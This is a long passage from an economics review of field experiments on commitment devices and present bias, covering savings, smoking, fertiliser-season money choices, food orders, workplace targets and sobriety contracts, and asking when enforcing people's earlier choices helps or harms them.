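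Bad luck could explain a larger share of the later defaults. After the first 35 clients had stopped, 79 remained, and a typical contract had about 15 instalments to go. If every emergency had forced a default, roughly 27 of these clients would have dropped out, and 28 did. This comparison overstates the role of bad luck, because clients could miss two payments and many emergencies must have been too small to stop them from saving. But clients who reported more emergencies were somewhat more likely to default, although the link is statistically weak.

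We would expect this early wave from people who underestimate their present bias. Like the gym member with her penalty of 2, they discover that the penalty they chose is too small only when the first payment is due.

John also has some direct evidence for this explanation. She measured present bias with choices between earlier and later sums of money. To measure how aware people were of their bias, she asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. People who showed present bias but reported little temptation were the most likely to sign and then default. Present-biased people who reported strong temptation tended to decline the contract, and those who did sign chose higher penalties.

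However, only 22 percent of defaulters showed present bias in the money choices, compared with 17 percent of the whole sample. John thinks, plausibly, that the test missed many cases, because more than a third of people took the earlier sum every time and so could not reveal a reversal. For most defaulters, then, the case that they underestimated their present bias rests on the timing of their defaults and the low penalties they chose.

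### Other explanations for the early defaults

A tropical storm hit the region in early December 2012, but 41 of the 63 accounts were already in default. Only three of 732 people reported losing income because of the power cuts that followed.

Emergencies seem too rare to explain the early wave of dropouts, even if some clients were unusually prone to them and dropped out first. A large share of clients would need to have had an emergency at least every three weeks, but the worst-hit client reported about one every eight weeks. People who had many emergencies in the year before the offer were also about as likely as anyone else to sign the contract, though they should have avoided it if they understood the risk.

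John asked people to predict their household income for the next six months and compared their predictions with the income they later reported. Those who signed had overestimated by more than those who declined. But defaulters had not overestimated significantly more than the clients who finished, so optimism about income may help explain who signed but not who defaulted.

Forgetfulness is harder to rule out as a cause of default. Clients received no reminders and had to take each deposit to the bank themselves. Those who lived further from the branch were no more likely to default, which suggests that the trip was not the main obstacle. But distance is a poor measure of forgetfulness, and some of the Pakistani clients valued a penalty only when it came with reminders.

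The marketers earned a small commission, so they may have talked people into signing. Several features of the experiment limited this risk. They followed a script, auditors checked that they did, and clients had a week to think before handing over any money. People who did better on a reasoning test were also more likely to sign, although clients who had been misled should have tended to do worse. (They were more likely to default as well, which is harder to explain.)

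Household conflict is a better-supported explanation for the defaults. People with less say over household decisions were no less likely than others to sign, but they defaulted more often than other signers. Some may have learned only after opening the account that their family objected to setting aside 150 pesos every week.

The timing therefore suggests that many clients signed contracts that did not suit them, but it does not show exactly what they had misjudged. This matters for enforcement because a client who underestimated temptation might want a larger penalty next time, while one whose family needs the money might want no contract at all.

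### Deposits against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract in which smokers built up their own penalty week by week. The bank that had offered the first locked account also ran this programme. Smokers opened an account with at least 50 pesos, and in most cases a collector visited every week to take further deposits. They could not withdraw anything for six months, after which they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or missed the test.

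Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 percent) signed. Six months later, 29 passed the test and 54 failed, so about two thirds of the signers lost their deposits.

The smokers who failed had staked much less, with an average of about 277 pesos in their accounts compared with about 1,080 pesos for those who passed. Only about one in ten of those who failed were still making deposits halfway through the contract. They could not withdraw their money, but they could stop adding to it, which limited their losses, as Giné and colleagues point out. This also kept the penalty small for the people who had the most trouble quitting.

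In the largest of the experiment's three waves, 35 of 49 clients forfeited their deposits, 25 of them without taking the test. The bank could not find 23 of these clients, and the other two refused. Presumably most had already given up trying to quit, since a smoker who expects to fail gains nothing by turning up.

The researchers tested people again after a year, with almost no warning and no deposits at stake. Of the 29 clients who had passed the first test, 14 passed again, and seven of the 54 who had failed now passed. A third of the clients who passed the second test had therefore broken their contract. Clients could pass the first test by giving up cigarettes for a few days, so keeping the contract did not necessarily mean they had quit.

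The offer still helped on average. After a year, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, in which 9 to 15 percent passed. (The ranges depend on how one counts the many people who did not take the test.) That is an improvement of more than a third, even though nine out of ten smokers turned the contract down and most of the rest broke it. Several clients who failed also said they had spent less on cigarettes, which may have made up for part of the money they lost.

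### Follow-through in other studies

John collected figures on take-up and follow-through from earlier research. The table lists some of them, together with her own instalment account.

| Commitment | Take-up | Measure of follow-through | Follow-through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on one's own weight loss | not known | Won the bet | 20% | $143 on average |
| Deposit against smoking | 11% | Passed the test at six months | 34% | All money in the account |
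| Prepaid doctor visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | Went to at least one visit | 34% | 90 to 135 rupees |
| Promise to lock away a coming tax refund | 37% | Deposited the refund | 43% | $75 |
| Instalment savings account | 27% | Made every payment | 45% | 150 to 300 pesos |
| Pledge to use the gym | 12% | Never went 14 days without a visit | 63% | $58 on average |
| Payments that depend on being sober | 32% to 49% | Passed an alcohol test | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
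| Data-entry contract that penalises low output | 36% | Met the target | 97% | Half of the day's earnings |

John had to choose a suitable measure for each study, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The weight-loss figure covers only people who had placed a bet, so it has no take-up rate. A bet also pays the winner, and some people may have wanted the money more than the discipline. *You can win by losing! Using self-betting as a commitment device*, by Hirt-Schierbaum and Ivets, reached a more favourable conclusion from DietBet, an online programme where financial incentives seemed to help people who bet on themselves.

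The gym pledge comes from an experiment at a large American company. In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) tested whether a commitment contract could prolong the effect of paying people to exercise. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, some employees received $10 per gym visit for four weeks, up to $30 a week. The researchers then invited one group of them to commit to two more months. Those who signed staked their own money on never going 14 days without a visit.

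The payments alone had only a small lasting effect. In the group that could also sign a contract, Royer and colleagues still detected a change in behaviour several years later. That is a better result than one would expect when only 12 percent signed, and it covers the whole group, including those who did not sign.

Much of the variation in the table probably reflects how hard the task was and how much people had at stake, so a high rate of follow-through may mean that people promised little. The gym pledge required only about one visit every two weeks, whereas the smokers had to overcome an addiction. Nearly all the workers under the data-entry contract succeeded, which John says is likely because the employer set a large penalty and the workers chose cautious targets.

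How often people break their commitments doesn't show how much the commitments changed their behavior, because some people would have done the same without them. John's survey includes a study by Bisin and Hyndman in which participants could set themselves deadlines. When they had one task, 57 percent finished on time, compared with 46 percent of a control group. When they had three tasks, 37 percent finished on time, compared with 47 percent of the control group. The deadlines seem to have helped with one task but not with three, which the completion rates would not show without the control groups.

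### How averages hide the people who lose

Most users of John's instalment account broke their contract, but offering the account still raised bank savings by 429 pesos relative to the control group, after subtracting the penalties. Offering the locked account raised them by only 148 pesos.

The 51 clients who finished had an average goal of about 2,700 pesos, so together they saved roughly 139,000 pesos. The 63 defaulters paid 11,370 pesos in penalties. Averaged over all 114 clients, that is about 1,200 pesos saved and 100 pesos lost per person. A bank that looked only at the average would consider the product a success, and would consider it nearly as successful if the penalties had been twice as large.

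The savings and the penalties are not directly comparable, however, because the savings were still the clients' own money, which they would otherwise have spent or kept elsewhere, while the penalties were lost. John calculates that the finishers could in principle have compensated the defaulters if reaching the goal was worth at least 223 pesos to each finisher, or about 8 percent of the average goal, though nobody did compensate them. That threshold seems low, since the offer made people more likely to buy what they were saving for without borrowing.

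John concludes that a majority of clients appear to have chosen a harmful contract. All 63 defaulters lost money, but the evidence of harm is clearest for 40 of them, about a third of all clients. The penalty took everything in the account for 31 of these people and more than half for the other nine. The remaining 23 defaulters got back at least half of what they had put in, and some may have saved money that they would otherwise have spent.

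The earlier locked account could have harmed clients in a different way, by keeping them from money they needed. Ashraf and colleagues therefore call its effect on welfare ambiguous. A rise in average savings doesn't show whether clients were better off, because the average may include money they urgently needed but could not withdraw.

### Why breaking a contract is not the same as wanting to leave it

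Apart from the emergency exemptions, John's instalment clients could get money back early only by defaulting. They could stop paying, wait for the bank to close the account and collect whatever remained after the penalty. Most defaulters do not seem to have done this deliberately, because clients with that plan would have waited until they had savings worth recovering. Of the 35 who stopped right after the opening deposit, 28 had agreed to a penalty at least as large as that deposit, so they had nothing to collect.

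Many of the defaulters probably never decided to leave the contract. A client could default just by putting off going to the bank three times. Someone who means to go every week but never does may still want the contract to stay in force, and about 29 percent of the defaulters asked for a second contract when John's team offered one.

Keeping a contract is just as ambiguous as evidence of whether someone wanted it enforced. Giné and colleagues describe a woman who passed the six-month smoking test while working in a bar where customers and coworkers kept offering her cigarettes. She said she had resisted for fear of losing her savings. She may gladly have accepted a release on some evenings, but the bank recorded her as a success. She later started smoking again and was not sure whether she would sign another contract.

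Formal requests for release are not a reliable guide either. In John's survey, about 11 percent of people reported that an earner in their household had been seriously ill. At that rate, about 13 of the 114 instalment clients would have had a seriously ill earner in the household, and such clients were more likely to default. Some of them could probably have claimed the medical exemption, but nobody did. They may have forgotten it or decided that 150 pesos was not worth the trouble, so the lack of requests does not show that everyone was happy to pay.

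In John's study, marketers collected the opening deposit a week after people signed up. That week was the closest thing to a free exit, because the contracts had not yet taken effect and anyone could change their mind without penalty. Of the 159 people who signed up for the instalment account, 45 (28 percent) never paid the deposit. For the locked account, it was 24 out of 116 (21 percent). John counts these people as never having accepted, which makes sense in a study of savings, but they had agreed to a commitment and dropped it within a week, before missing an instalment. Some may just have been short of cash that day, and others may have signed only to be polite to the marketer.

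## Experiments that let people revise an earlier choice

John's savers could drop out free of charge only in the week before their contracts began. Some researchers have created such an exit on purpose. They ask people to make a choice that looks final, then come back before it takes effect and offer to let them change it for free. Enforcing the original choice would have gone against what people wanted that day only if they change it.

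In some of these experiments, the researchers made the choice binding although participants had not asked for this. Their results show how often people want to change a choice they are bound to, which may differ from how often people who ask for a commitment device regret it.

### Reopening a choice about a month's wages

In *Revising Commitments* (2018), Giné, Goldberg and colleagues studied tobacco farmers in central Malawi. In a survey from a 2012 version of the paper, 85 percent of farmers planned to use fertiliser in the coming season. Eight months later, half of the farmers said they had used less than planned, and most of those had used less than half the planned amount.

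In early 2010, interviewers visited 1,071 married couples and questioned husbands and wives separately. Each person divided 20 beans between two dishes. A bean in the first dish stood for 100 kwacha on an earlier date, and a bean in the second stood for a larger sum 30 days later. The beans represented at least 2,000 kwacha (about $13), roughly a month's wages. There were five bonuses for waiting, ranging from 10 to 100 percent. For each bonus, people divided the beans once between the next day and a month later, and once between days 61 and 91.

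A roll of the dice then determined which of the couple's 20 choices would be paid out. The spouse who had made that choice received two dated vouchers to exchange for cash in the nearest town. The interviewers said that nobody could change the dates.

If the dice had picked a choice about days 61 and 91, an interviewer came back unannounced on a random day 2 to 16 days before the first payment. The team looked for 722 people and reached 661. The interviewer set out the original division in two dishes, put two empty dishes next to them and handed over 20 new beans. People could copy their old division or make a new one at the same rate, and this time their choice was certain to count.

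Of the 661 people, 432 (65 percent) changed the division. Of those, 52 percent moved money to the earlier date and 48 percent to the later one.

Many of the changes were large. Of the people who revised, 64 percent moved at least four beans, a fifth of the total. A quarter of those who wanted money sooner moved at least half of their beans, compared with about 15 percent of those who wanted it later. But because the changes went in both directions, the average shift towards the earlier date was only 61 kwacha, or 3 percent of the money.

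Strictly enforcing the vouchers would have gone against the wishes of two thirds of these people. A locked savings account would have done so for only one third, because it prevents early withdrawals but lets people leave money in for longer.

### How many of the revisions came from weak self-control

Some of the revisions were probably noise, because people often answered similar questions differently within the first interview. When they divided the beans at the same rate for the near dates and for the distant ones, the two divisions differed by at least two beans in 54 percent of cases. A similar share of people, about 57 percent, changed their division by at least two beans on the second visit, weeks later, when their earlier choice was in front of them.

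Most people understood the task, at least roughly. A higher bonus for waiting should raise the sum people take at the later date, and it did in 81 percent of comparisons, compared with the 57 percent expected from random answers.

Giné and colleagues warn that some people may also have revised their choice at the second visit because they felt the interviewer expected it. Participants had to place all the beans again, so they could not keep their choice by doing nothing. The researchers set out the old division to make it easy to copy, but they could not measure how many people revised just to please the interviewer.

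Present bias explains some of the revisions. As a sign of it, Giné and colleagues counted how often each person in the first interview took more of the money on the earlier date when that date was tomorrow than when it was two months away. They left out the pair of answers that included the choice that became real. Otherwise, someone who had put few beans on day 61 by accident would both look present-biased and tend to add beans on the second visit, so chance alone would create a link between present bias and revisions.

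Even with this precaution, people who looked present-biased in all four remaining pairs moved about 200 kwacha more towards the earlier date than people who looked present-biased in none of them. The link appeared only among the two thirds of participants whose need for money seemed similar in both periods. The others responded more strongly to the bonus when the dates were distant, which suggests they expected their need for money to be different by then. People with that expectation can look present-biased without having a reason to revise.

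The timing of the second visit provides cleaner evidence because the researchers chose it at random. People whose visit was due six days or less before the first payment moved about 125 kwacha more towards the earlier date than people with an earlier visit. Given the overall average of 61 kwacha, this implies a shift of roughly 145 kwacha for people due a visit in the last six days and about 20 kwacha for the rest, so the first group accounted for most of the average move towards earlier money. The true effect may be larger, because every visit came at least a day before the payment and so could not test the pull of immediate cash.

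Giné and colleagues also looked for other reasons people might revise their choices, since each calls for a different kind of commitment device. If people revise because relatives press them for money, a device should block the relatives' access to the money but not the owner's. If they revise because of emergencies or mistakes, it should allow exceptions for emergencies or let people correct their mistakes.

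People did not move noticeably towards what their spouse had wanted, and having many relatives in the village made little difference. These estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects. The researchers also found no clear link with deaths in the family, lost income or financial literacy, but they could not rule out large effects. Only about 2 percent of households had a death in the family, and the farmers expected almost no income in the lean season before the harvest, so they had little to lose. A study after the harvest might well find that shocks matter more.

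Together with age, education and wealth, these factors explained only about 5 percent of the variation in revisions. Present bias affected some people, but most of the revisions have no known cause.

Giné and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about commitment devices. They argue that, judged by the preferences people have further in advance, binding could help some farmers a good deal and the lost flexibility would do little harm. They add that present bias was far from universal and that policies should not burden people with commitments they don't need. The second point seems better supported than the first. The study did not find a reason for most revisions, but that doesn't show that people had none, and nearly half of the people who revised wanted to be more patient than their original choice allowed.

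### Who asks to be bound after changing an order

The farmers never had the chance to say whether they wanted a binding choice. In the food-delivery study mentioned earlier, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) first let people revise a choice and then asked whether they wanted the next one to be final.

The researchers worked with grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, where 389 customers signed up for free deliveries without knowing they were in an experiment. Customers filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the basket and some extra items from the same list, and unexpectedly offered the customer up to four swaps.

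At the first delivery, 38 percent of customers in Chicago and 39 percent in Los Angeles swapped something. Half of the Los Angeles customers received a second surprise offer a week later, and 67 percent of them accepted. Across all these deliveries, 46 percent of customers made at least one swap.

Unlike the revisions in Malawi, these changes tended to go in one direction. Of the 203 baskets that customers changed, 96 ended up with a smaller share of fruit and vegetables and 16 with a larger share. In the other 91, customers swapped one fruit or vegetable for another, or one snack for another, which left the share unchanged. About one in five of all baskets, including those nobody changed, became less healthy by this measure.

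Customers in Chicago could have swapped fruit and vegetables for snacks because the produce had spoiled. All of it was perishable, and none of the snacks were. Sadoff and colleagues therefore used mostly perishable snacks in Los Angeles, such as fresh sweet bread, and customers still swapped fruit and vegetables for snacks.

After the surprise, the researchers asked customers whether they wanted the chance to make swaps at a later delivery. Those who declined had to take what they had ordered.

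| | Chicago | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to be bound | 33% | 78% |
| Among those who had swapped at the first delivery | 22% | 59% |
| Among those who had not | 40% | 90% |

The large gap between the cities shows how much the offer itself can matter. In Chicago, the researchers phoned a few days before the delivery and asked whether to bring extra items. In Los Angeles, they asked right after the customer had ordered, and described the alternative as sticking to the order. People may be more willing to be bound when temptation is further away, as the theory of present bias suggests. But the wording and the customers also differed, and half of the Los Angeles customers had two chances to say yes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

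In both cities, customers who had swapped were less likely to ask to be bound. If we also count swaps at the second surprise delivery, 44 percent of those who had ever swapped asked to be bound, compared with 60 percent of the others. Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them.

A simpler explanation for at least some customers is that they had swapped food only a week or two earlier and knew they might do it again. Anyone glad of the swap would want the same chance next time, and in more than half of the changed baskets the swap did not make the food less healthy. Customers who had swapped nothing gave up little by declining that chance.

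The commitment mostly bound people who were going to keep their order anyway. Sadoff and colleagues calculated that the offer would not have changed 82 percent of the baskets, because the customer either had not swapped anything or later declined to be bound. They predicted that the offer would increase the fruit and vegetables people received by only about 1 percent. A randomized comparison in Los Angeles suggested a gain of 6 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

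### Whether holding everyone to their order would help

A shop could instead hold all customers to their orders. To evaluate this policy, Sadoff and colleagues estimated how much each customer valued features of the food, such as its fat content or whether it was a fruit. They made one estimate from the advance order and another from the basket after any swaps. The first is close to the long-run criterion, while the second uses the customer's preferences at the time they could swap.

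The estimates treat individual choices as partly accidental, so a swap can count as an improvement even when judged by the preferences shown in the advance order. For example, a customer who ordered mostly fruit gains by those preferences if they swap a bag of chips for an apple.

The swap was harmful by both standards for 69 of the 203 changed baskets and beneficial by both for 66. The standards gave different results for the other 68. In 67 of these, the swap was harmful by the person's advance preferences but beneficial by their preferences on the day. Enforcing every order would therefore harm some people by either standard.

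| Policy | Customers affected | Worse off, by advance preferences | Worse off, by preferences of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to bind those who ask | about 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Hold everyone to their order | about 45% | about 15% | about 30% |
| Hold only those whose swaps seem harmful | about 20% | 0.2% | 7% |

To choose people for the last policy, the researchers made a third estimate of each customer's tastes, based only on foods that the customer never swapped. The policy looks very good partly because of this method. The third estimate uses choices that also went into the other two, so the three will tend to agree. The researchers also chose whom to bind after seeing their swaps, whereas a shop would have to predict who would make a harmful swap.

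None of this shows how many of the people who chose to commit would later have wanted to get out of the commitment, because the delivery person brought them no extra items to swap.

### Overriding the decision to commit

To find out what people who commit to a choice would do if released, researchers have to set some of their commitments aside. Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026, *When choice matters*) did this in Peru with participants in the long-running Young Lives study, who were due to have a blood test and would need a snack afterwards. The day before the test, the researchers asked them to choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks, and to say whether they wanted to fix that choice or decide at the time.

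Of the participants, 68.5 percent wanted to fix their snack in advance. Explaining to a random group beforehand why people might want to do this made no significant difference to how many did. Similarly, in the first version of the gym experiment, showing members a graph of their own attendance did not change how many wanted a commitment.

The researchers then followed the wishes of one randomly chosen group and overrode those of the other. In the second group, people who had fixed their snack had to choose again on the spot. Because release was random, the people held to their choice should have been similar at the outset to those released from it.

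Letting people change their choice led some who had committed to a healthy snack to switch to an unhealthy one. Enforcement would have kept them to their plan, as a commitment device is supposed to do. But some people who had committed to an unhealthy snack switched to a healthy one when they were allowed to, and enforcement would have held them to a snack they no longer wanted.

Favara and colleagues conclude that commitment devices need careful targeting. This makes sense if the aim is healthier eating, which is different from giving people what they asked for. Someone who commits to an unhealthy snack has asked to be held to that choice just as clearly as someone who commits to a healthy one. A clinic that enforced only the healthy choices would be promoting its own idea of a good diet, even if many of its patients shared that idea.

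The opposite effects are also weaker evidence of temptation than they may seem. With only two kinds of snack, anyone who switches from the healthy one must choose the unhealthy one, and vice versa. If a few people in each group changed their minds at random, releasing them from their earlier choices would produce both effects. Temptation would lead people who had fixed a healthy snack to switch more often than those who had fixed an unhealthy one.

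### How consistent people can reverse their choices

Present bias need not be the reason people switch towards the unhealthy option, even if nearly everyone does. Strack and Taubinsky designed their example of the person who may have overeaten, described earlier, to match an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. In that experiment, about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20 percent did when the researchers let them choose again on the day.

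Suppose 62 percent of people know a week ahead whether they will have overeaten by the day of the snack, and 38 percent don't. Those who don't know all choose the healthy snack to be safe. Of those who do know, only the 20 percent who will have overeaten choose it. So about 50 percent of people choose the healthy snack in advance (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, everyone knows, so only 20 percent want it. Every switch goes from healthy to unhealthy, although nobody in the example has a self-control problem.

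Enforcement would be a mistake here. People who did not know gain 1 on four days out of five by choosing freely on the day instead of always eating the healthy snack, and they lose nothing on the fifth. Holding them to the healthy snack would therefore make them worse off by 0.8 a day on average. If present bias had caused the same switches, the long-run criterion would support enforcement.

Revisions rule out consistent preferences only if people reverse their ranking of some pair of options every time. Strack and Taubinsky prove this for options on a single scale, such as how much work to do today, when people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If people keep their original ranking even occasionally, they may have had a very good reason on those occasions, which could justify the advance choice.

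The Malawi data fall far short of that standard, since many people kept their division and nearly half of those who revised it moved money to a later date. The effect of the last six days is harder to attribute to learning, because the farmers would have had to learn something in the final week that mostly made them want money sooner. That could happen in a lean season, for instance if families found their maize running out, but present bias seems the more natural explanation.

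The grocery data have a similar problem. Sadoff and colleagues tested whether random changes in taste could explain the swaps and firmly rejected the idea, but their test assumes that these changes follow the same pattern when people order and when the food arrives. Strack and Taubinsky point out that in this kind of model any food can be someone's favourite on some days, which is enough for a consistent person's choices to fit the data.

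Customers' choices across deliveries also provide direct evidence that their circumstances mattered. People who switched to less healthy food at one delivery were only slightly more likely than others to do so at another, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that lasting differences between people therefore explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in switching. Most of the rest could come from hunger, visitors or the other food in the kitchen that day.

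Assumptions about learning also affect estimates of β. Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to do half of a task in the first of two sessions but do only 45 percent of it on average when the session arrives. Under the usual assumptions, this behaviour implies a β of about 0.7 or 0.8. Under other assumptions about what people learned and when, it could imply a β as low as 0.15 or as high as 8. A value above 1 means the opposite of present bias.

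### What would tell learning from temptation

Asking people whether they want a commitment does not reliably show who has present bias, because uncertainty can deter people who have it and confusion can attract people who don't. Strack and Taubinsky propose asking people, both in advance and on the day, which snack they prefer and how much money they would give up to get it. The money would change hands at a later date in both cases.

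A consistent person's price in advance should equal their average price on the day. Suppose someone would give up $1 in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $5 for it one time in five, and $1 for the unhealthy snack the other four times. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. This is less than the $1 they offered in advance, so learning alone cannot explain the change. If they had offered only $0.20 in advance, they would have made the same choices and been consistent.

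The same method can measure β. Strack and Taubinsky cite an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, who asked how much work people would do for different amounts of money. If people want $10 to do an extra task next week, but on average $12 to do it today and collect the money later, their β is 10/12, or about 0.83.

The idea could also apply to release from a contract. Suppose later money is counted in the same units as later health. A week before a visit, the gym member with a β of 0.5 and a penalty of 6 would pay up to 2 to keep the contract, because it gets her to the gym. On the morning of the visit, she would pay up to 6 to cancel it.

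A second member, by comparison, has no present bias but wakes up with a cold one day in ten, which raises the effort of a visit from 8 to 12. On the other nine days, she would go to the gym without the penalty, so she would pay nothing for release. When she has a cold, she would still go to avoid the penalty, at a net loss of 2, so she would pay up to 2 for release. On average, she would pay 0.2 for release on the day, the same amount she would pay a week ahead. Both members sometimes want to cancel on the day, but only the first puts a different average value on release on the day than she did a week ahead.

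This test works only if the value of the money stays the same. Strack and Taubinsky consider that plausible for small sums paid well after the choice, but not for large sums when people may run short of cash in the meantime. For the farmers in Malawi, a month's wages in the lean season could easily have become more valuable between the two visits, so the researchers would have needed a smaller, later payment for comparison.

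## Repeat demand: whether people commit again after being held to it

Whether people commit again is easier to observe than what they would pay for release. People who commit again have already lived under the device, whereas at first they had to guess how it would feel and whether it would work. That experience should have cleared up some of any confusion behind their first decision, so they are more likely to want enforcement than people who have committed only once.

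The decision to commit again can still be misleading evidence of what people want. A bank that invites its clients to sign again learns nothing about the people who turned it down at first. Habit can lead some people to renew, and others to stop because they have become regular savers and no longer need the device. People may also find it harder to refuse a marketer or researcher they have known for weeks.

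### Who came back to the Philippine savings account

After all the savings plans in John's experiment had ended, her team went back to the clients who had instalment accounts. The team explained that the bank would keep offering the account if enough people wanted it, and that clients could pre-order a second one. A pre-order did not oblige anyone to deposit money, but to discourage idle promises, it required a good deal of paperwork, including a new savings plan and a new choice of penalty.

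About two thirds of the 51 clients who had completed their first plan pre-ordered a new contract. Many had already asked the bank whether they could roll their account over into one.

In John's count of all 114 clients, 71 percent of defaulters and 35 percent of finishers declined to pre-order. The regression sample of 108 clients, about 59 defaulters and 49 finishers, is consistent with this. In that sample, 50 clients (46 percent) pre-ordered. If two thirds of the finishers did so, they placed about 33 of the orders, and the other 17 came from 29 percent of the defaulters.

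Finishers were more than twice as likely to return, but about a third of the repeat orders came from people who had lost money the first time. Some of them may have decided that a higher penalty would work, while others may have been about to repeat their mistake.

Some pre-orders would not have become accounts, since 28 percent of the people who signed in the first round never paid the opening deposit. At that rate, only about 37 of the 114 clients would have opened a second account.

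John treats the 55 percent of clients who declined another contract as a cautious estimate of the share who had chosen the first one by mistake. She notes that some who completed the first contract may have declined because they had already saved what they needed. Counting only the defaulters who declined lowers the figure to about 40 percent.

Clients who showed present bias in the money choices but reported little temptation were especially unlikely to pre-order. They were also the group most likely to have signed and defaulted in the first round. Present-biased clients who reported strong temptation were more likely than others to order again. John finds this encouraging because it suggests that people who had defaulted learned something about themselves. But the evidence is thin, since only about 14 of the defaulters showed present bias.

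Clients who had more emergencies during the contract were more likely to default but not noticeably less likely to order again, though with so few clients a moderate effect could have gone undetected. This makes sense if they blamed the default on bad luck, such as a flood, which is no reason to avoid another savings plan. People with little say over household money defaulted more and were less likely to order again, and they may have learned more about their families than about their own self-control.

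### When leaving is the right lesson

A defaulter who refuses a second contract may have learned that it does not suit them, or may have given up too soon, and it is hard to tell which. Suppose the gym member from the earlier example pays her penalty of 2 and realises that her β is 0.5, not 0.7. If bad days never happen, she should sign again with a penalty of 6, which would get her to the gym. If she refuses all further contracts instead, one bad experience has put her off something that would have helped.

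But if three days in ten are bad, that contract would do her more harm than good, and she is right to refuse it. In both cases, the gym would see her default and then refuse.

The defaulters in the Philippines had another reason to refuse. They could name a higher penalty on the new form, but under the terms of the first account, the bank could collect only what a client had already deposited. Most of the defaults happened at the start, when that was just the opening balance. A client who had correctly concluded that 150 pesos was too little to keep them saving would have had to deposit more right away, and anyone who couldn't do that could reasonably decline.

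### Data-entry workers who could choose again and again

John's clients chose a second time only once, several months after their first choice. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) gave people many more chances to choose again. They ran a 13-month experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, and for eight of those months varied the contracts of 102 full-time workers from day to day. Workers normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly, plus 15 rupees for turning up. On a typical day, they entered about 5,300 fields and earned about 173 rupees.

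On a random half of their working days, workers could set a target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it and half that rate on everything they had entered if they fell short. A target of zero left the ordinary contract in place. Since a target could never raise the pay for a given amount of work, setting one above zero meant accepting a commitment contract.

On a quarter of days everyone worked under the ordinary contract, and on the remaining quarter the researchers imposed a target. Even workers who never set a target themselves therefore experienced working under one, which matters for interpreting later choices. In the Philippines, only the people who had signed up had that experience.

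Workers who were present set a target 36 percent of the time, but 16 percent of workers never set one and a quarter set one at least 60 percent of the time. Having the option to set a target raised output by 2 percent. If that gain came entirely from days when workers set one, a target raised output by about 6 percent, as much as an 18 percent increase in the piece rate would have. Workers missed only 2.6 percent of their targets. Kaur and colleagues estimate that they would have missed about 9 percent without the penalty.

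To test whether the workers who set targets were the ones with self-control problems, the researchers needed a measure of self-control that did not depend on the targets. They paid workers once a week and assigned the payday at random. Output was 8 percent higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning, presumably because effort is easier when the reward is close. If a worker's output under the ordinary contract jumped on paydays, that worker probably had more trouble than others working hard when pay was far off.

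At first, workers with large and small payday jumps set targets about equally often. After two months, those with large jumps were 21 percentage points more likely to set them. Over the same period, the daily benefit of having the option grew by about 9 rupees.

Most of the change came from workers who didn't need the targets. Those with small payday jumps set targets about 10 percentage points less often after two months, while the increase among the others was too small to distinguish from chance. However, some workers seem to have become more willing to set targets. A quarter of those with large payday jumps set none in their first ten working days, and after two months these workers set them about 15 percentage points more often. The main comparison does not follow a fixed group of workers, so changes in who was employed may explain part of the result.

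The payday jumps stayed the same size as workers gained experience, so those who kept setting targets still had the problem. That makes it less likely that they were setting targets merely out of habit.

Failure affected the two groups differently. After missing a target, workers with small payday jumps became 12 points less likely to set one in future, and they also set lower ones. On average, workers with large jumps carried on as before, although they missed about 5 percent of their own targets, compared with less than 1 percent for the others. If failure simply discouraged people, we would expect it to put off those who failed most. Here it put off those who had least to gain, which looks more like learning. (Missed targets were not random, and nearly all of those missed by the workers with small jumps must have been ones that the researchers had imposed.)

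### Uncertainty can also put people off

Workers who want to be bound should prefer to set a target the evening before, when the effort still seems distant. Kaur and colleagues tested this by letting workers choose in the evening on some days and in the morning on others. Overall, the timing made no difference.

The researchers later found a likely reason. Network slowdowns badly affected some of the office's computers, and workers could not tell in the evening how fast the network would be the next day. Workers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning on reliable computers, but slightly less likely to on unreliable ones. So someone who doesn't renew a commitment may still want help with self-control, but not at the risk of losing half a day's pay to a slow network.

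In a survey at the end of the study, 73 percent of 70 workers agreed that rules against absence would be good because such rules would help them come to work more often. Agreeing had no consequences for them, but they had spent months under targets, and most still liked the idea of more enforcement.

### Rickshaw drivers who gave up money for a sobriety condition

The data-entry workers gave up nothing if they met their targets. Schilbach (2019) asked in *Alcohol and Self-Control* whether people would commit repeatedly even if doing so guaranteed a loss. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who reported an average of three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, they visited an office every evening except Sunday and took a breath test.

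One group of drivers first spent three days on a sobriety contract that paid 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. They then chose between this contract and a fixed sum, paid whether or not they were sober, for the next six working days. They made this choice for three different sums, and the researchers carried out one of the three choices, drawn at random. The drivers chose again a week later and once more at the end.

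A driver who chooses the sobriety contract over a fixed 90 rupees a day may just expect to be sober most days and earn more. One who turns down 120 rupees can't earn more by doing so, since that is the most the contract pays. One who turns down 150 rupees gives up 30 rupees on each sober day and 90 on each day he isn't sober, when a typical day's work brings in about 300.

Each week, about half of the drivers turned down the 120 rupees and about a third turned down the 150. Demand rose slightly over time. Schilbach argues that if the drivers had misunderstood the offer, demand should have fallen as they found out what it cost.

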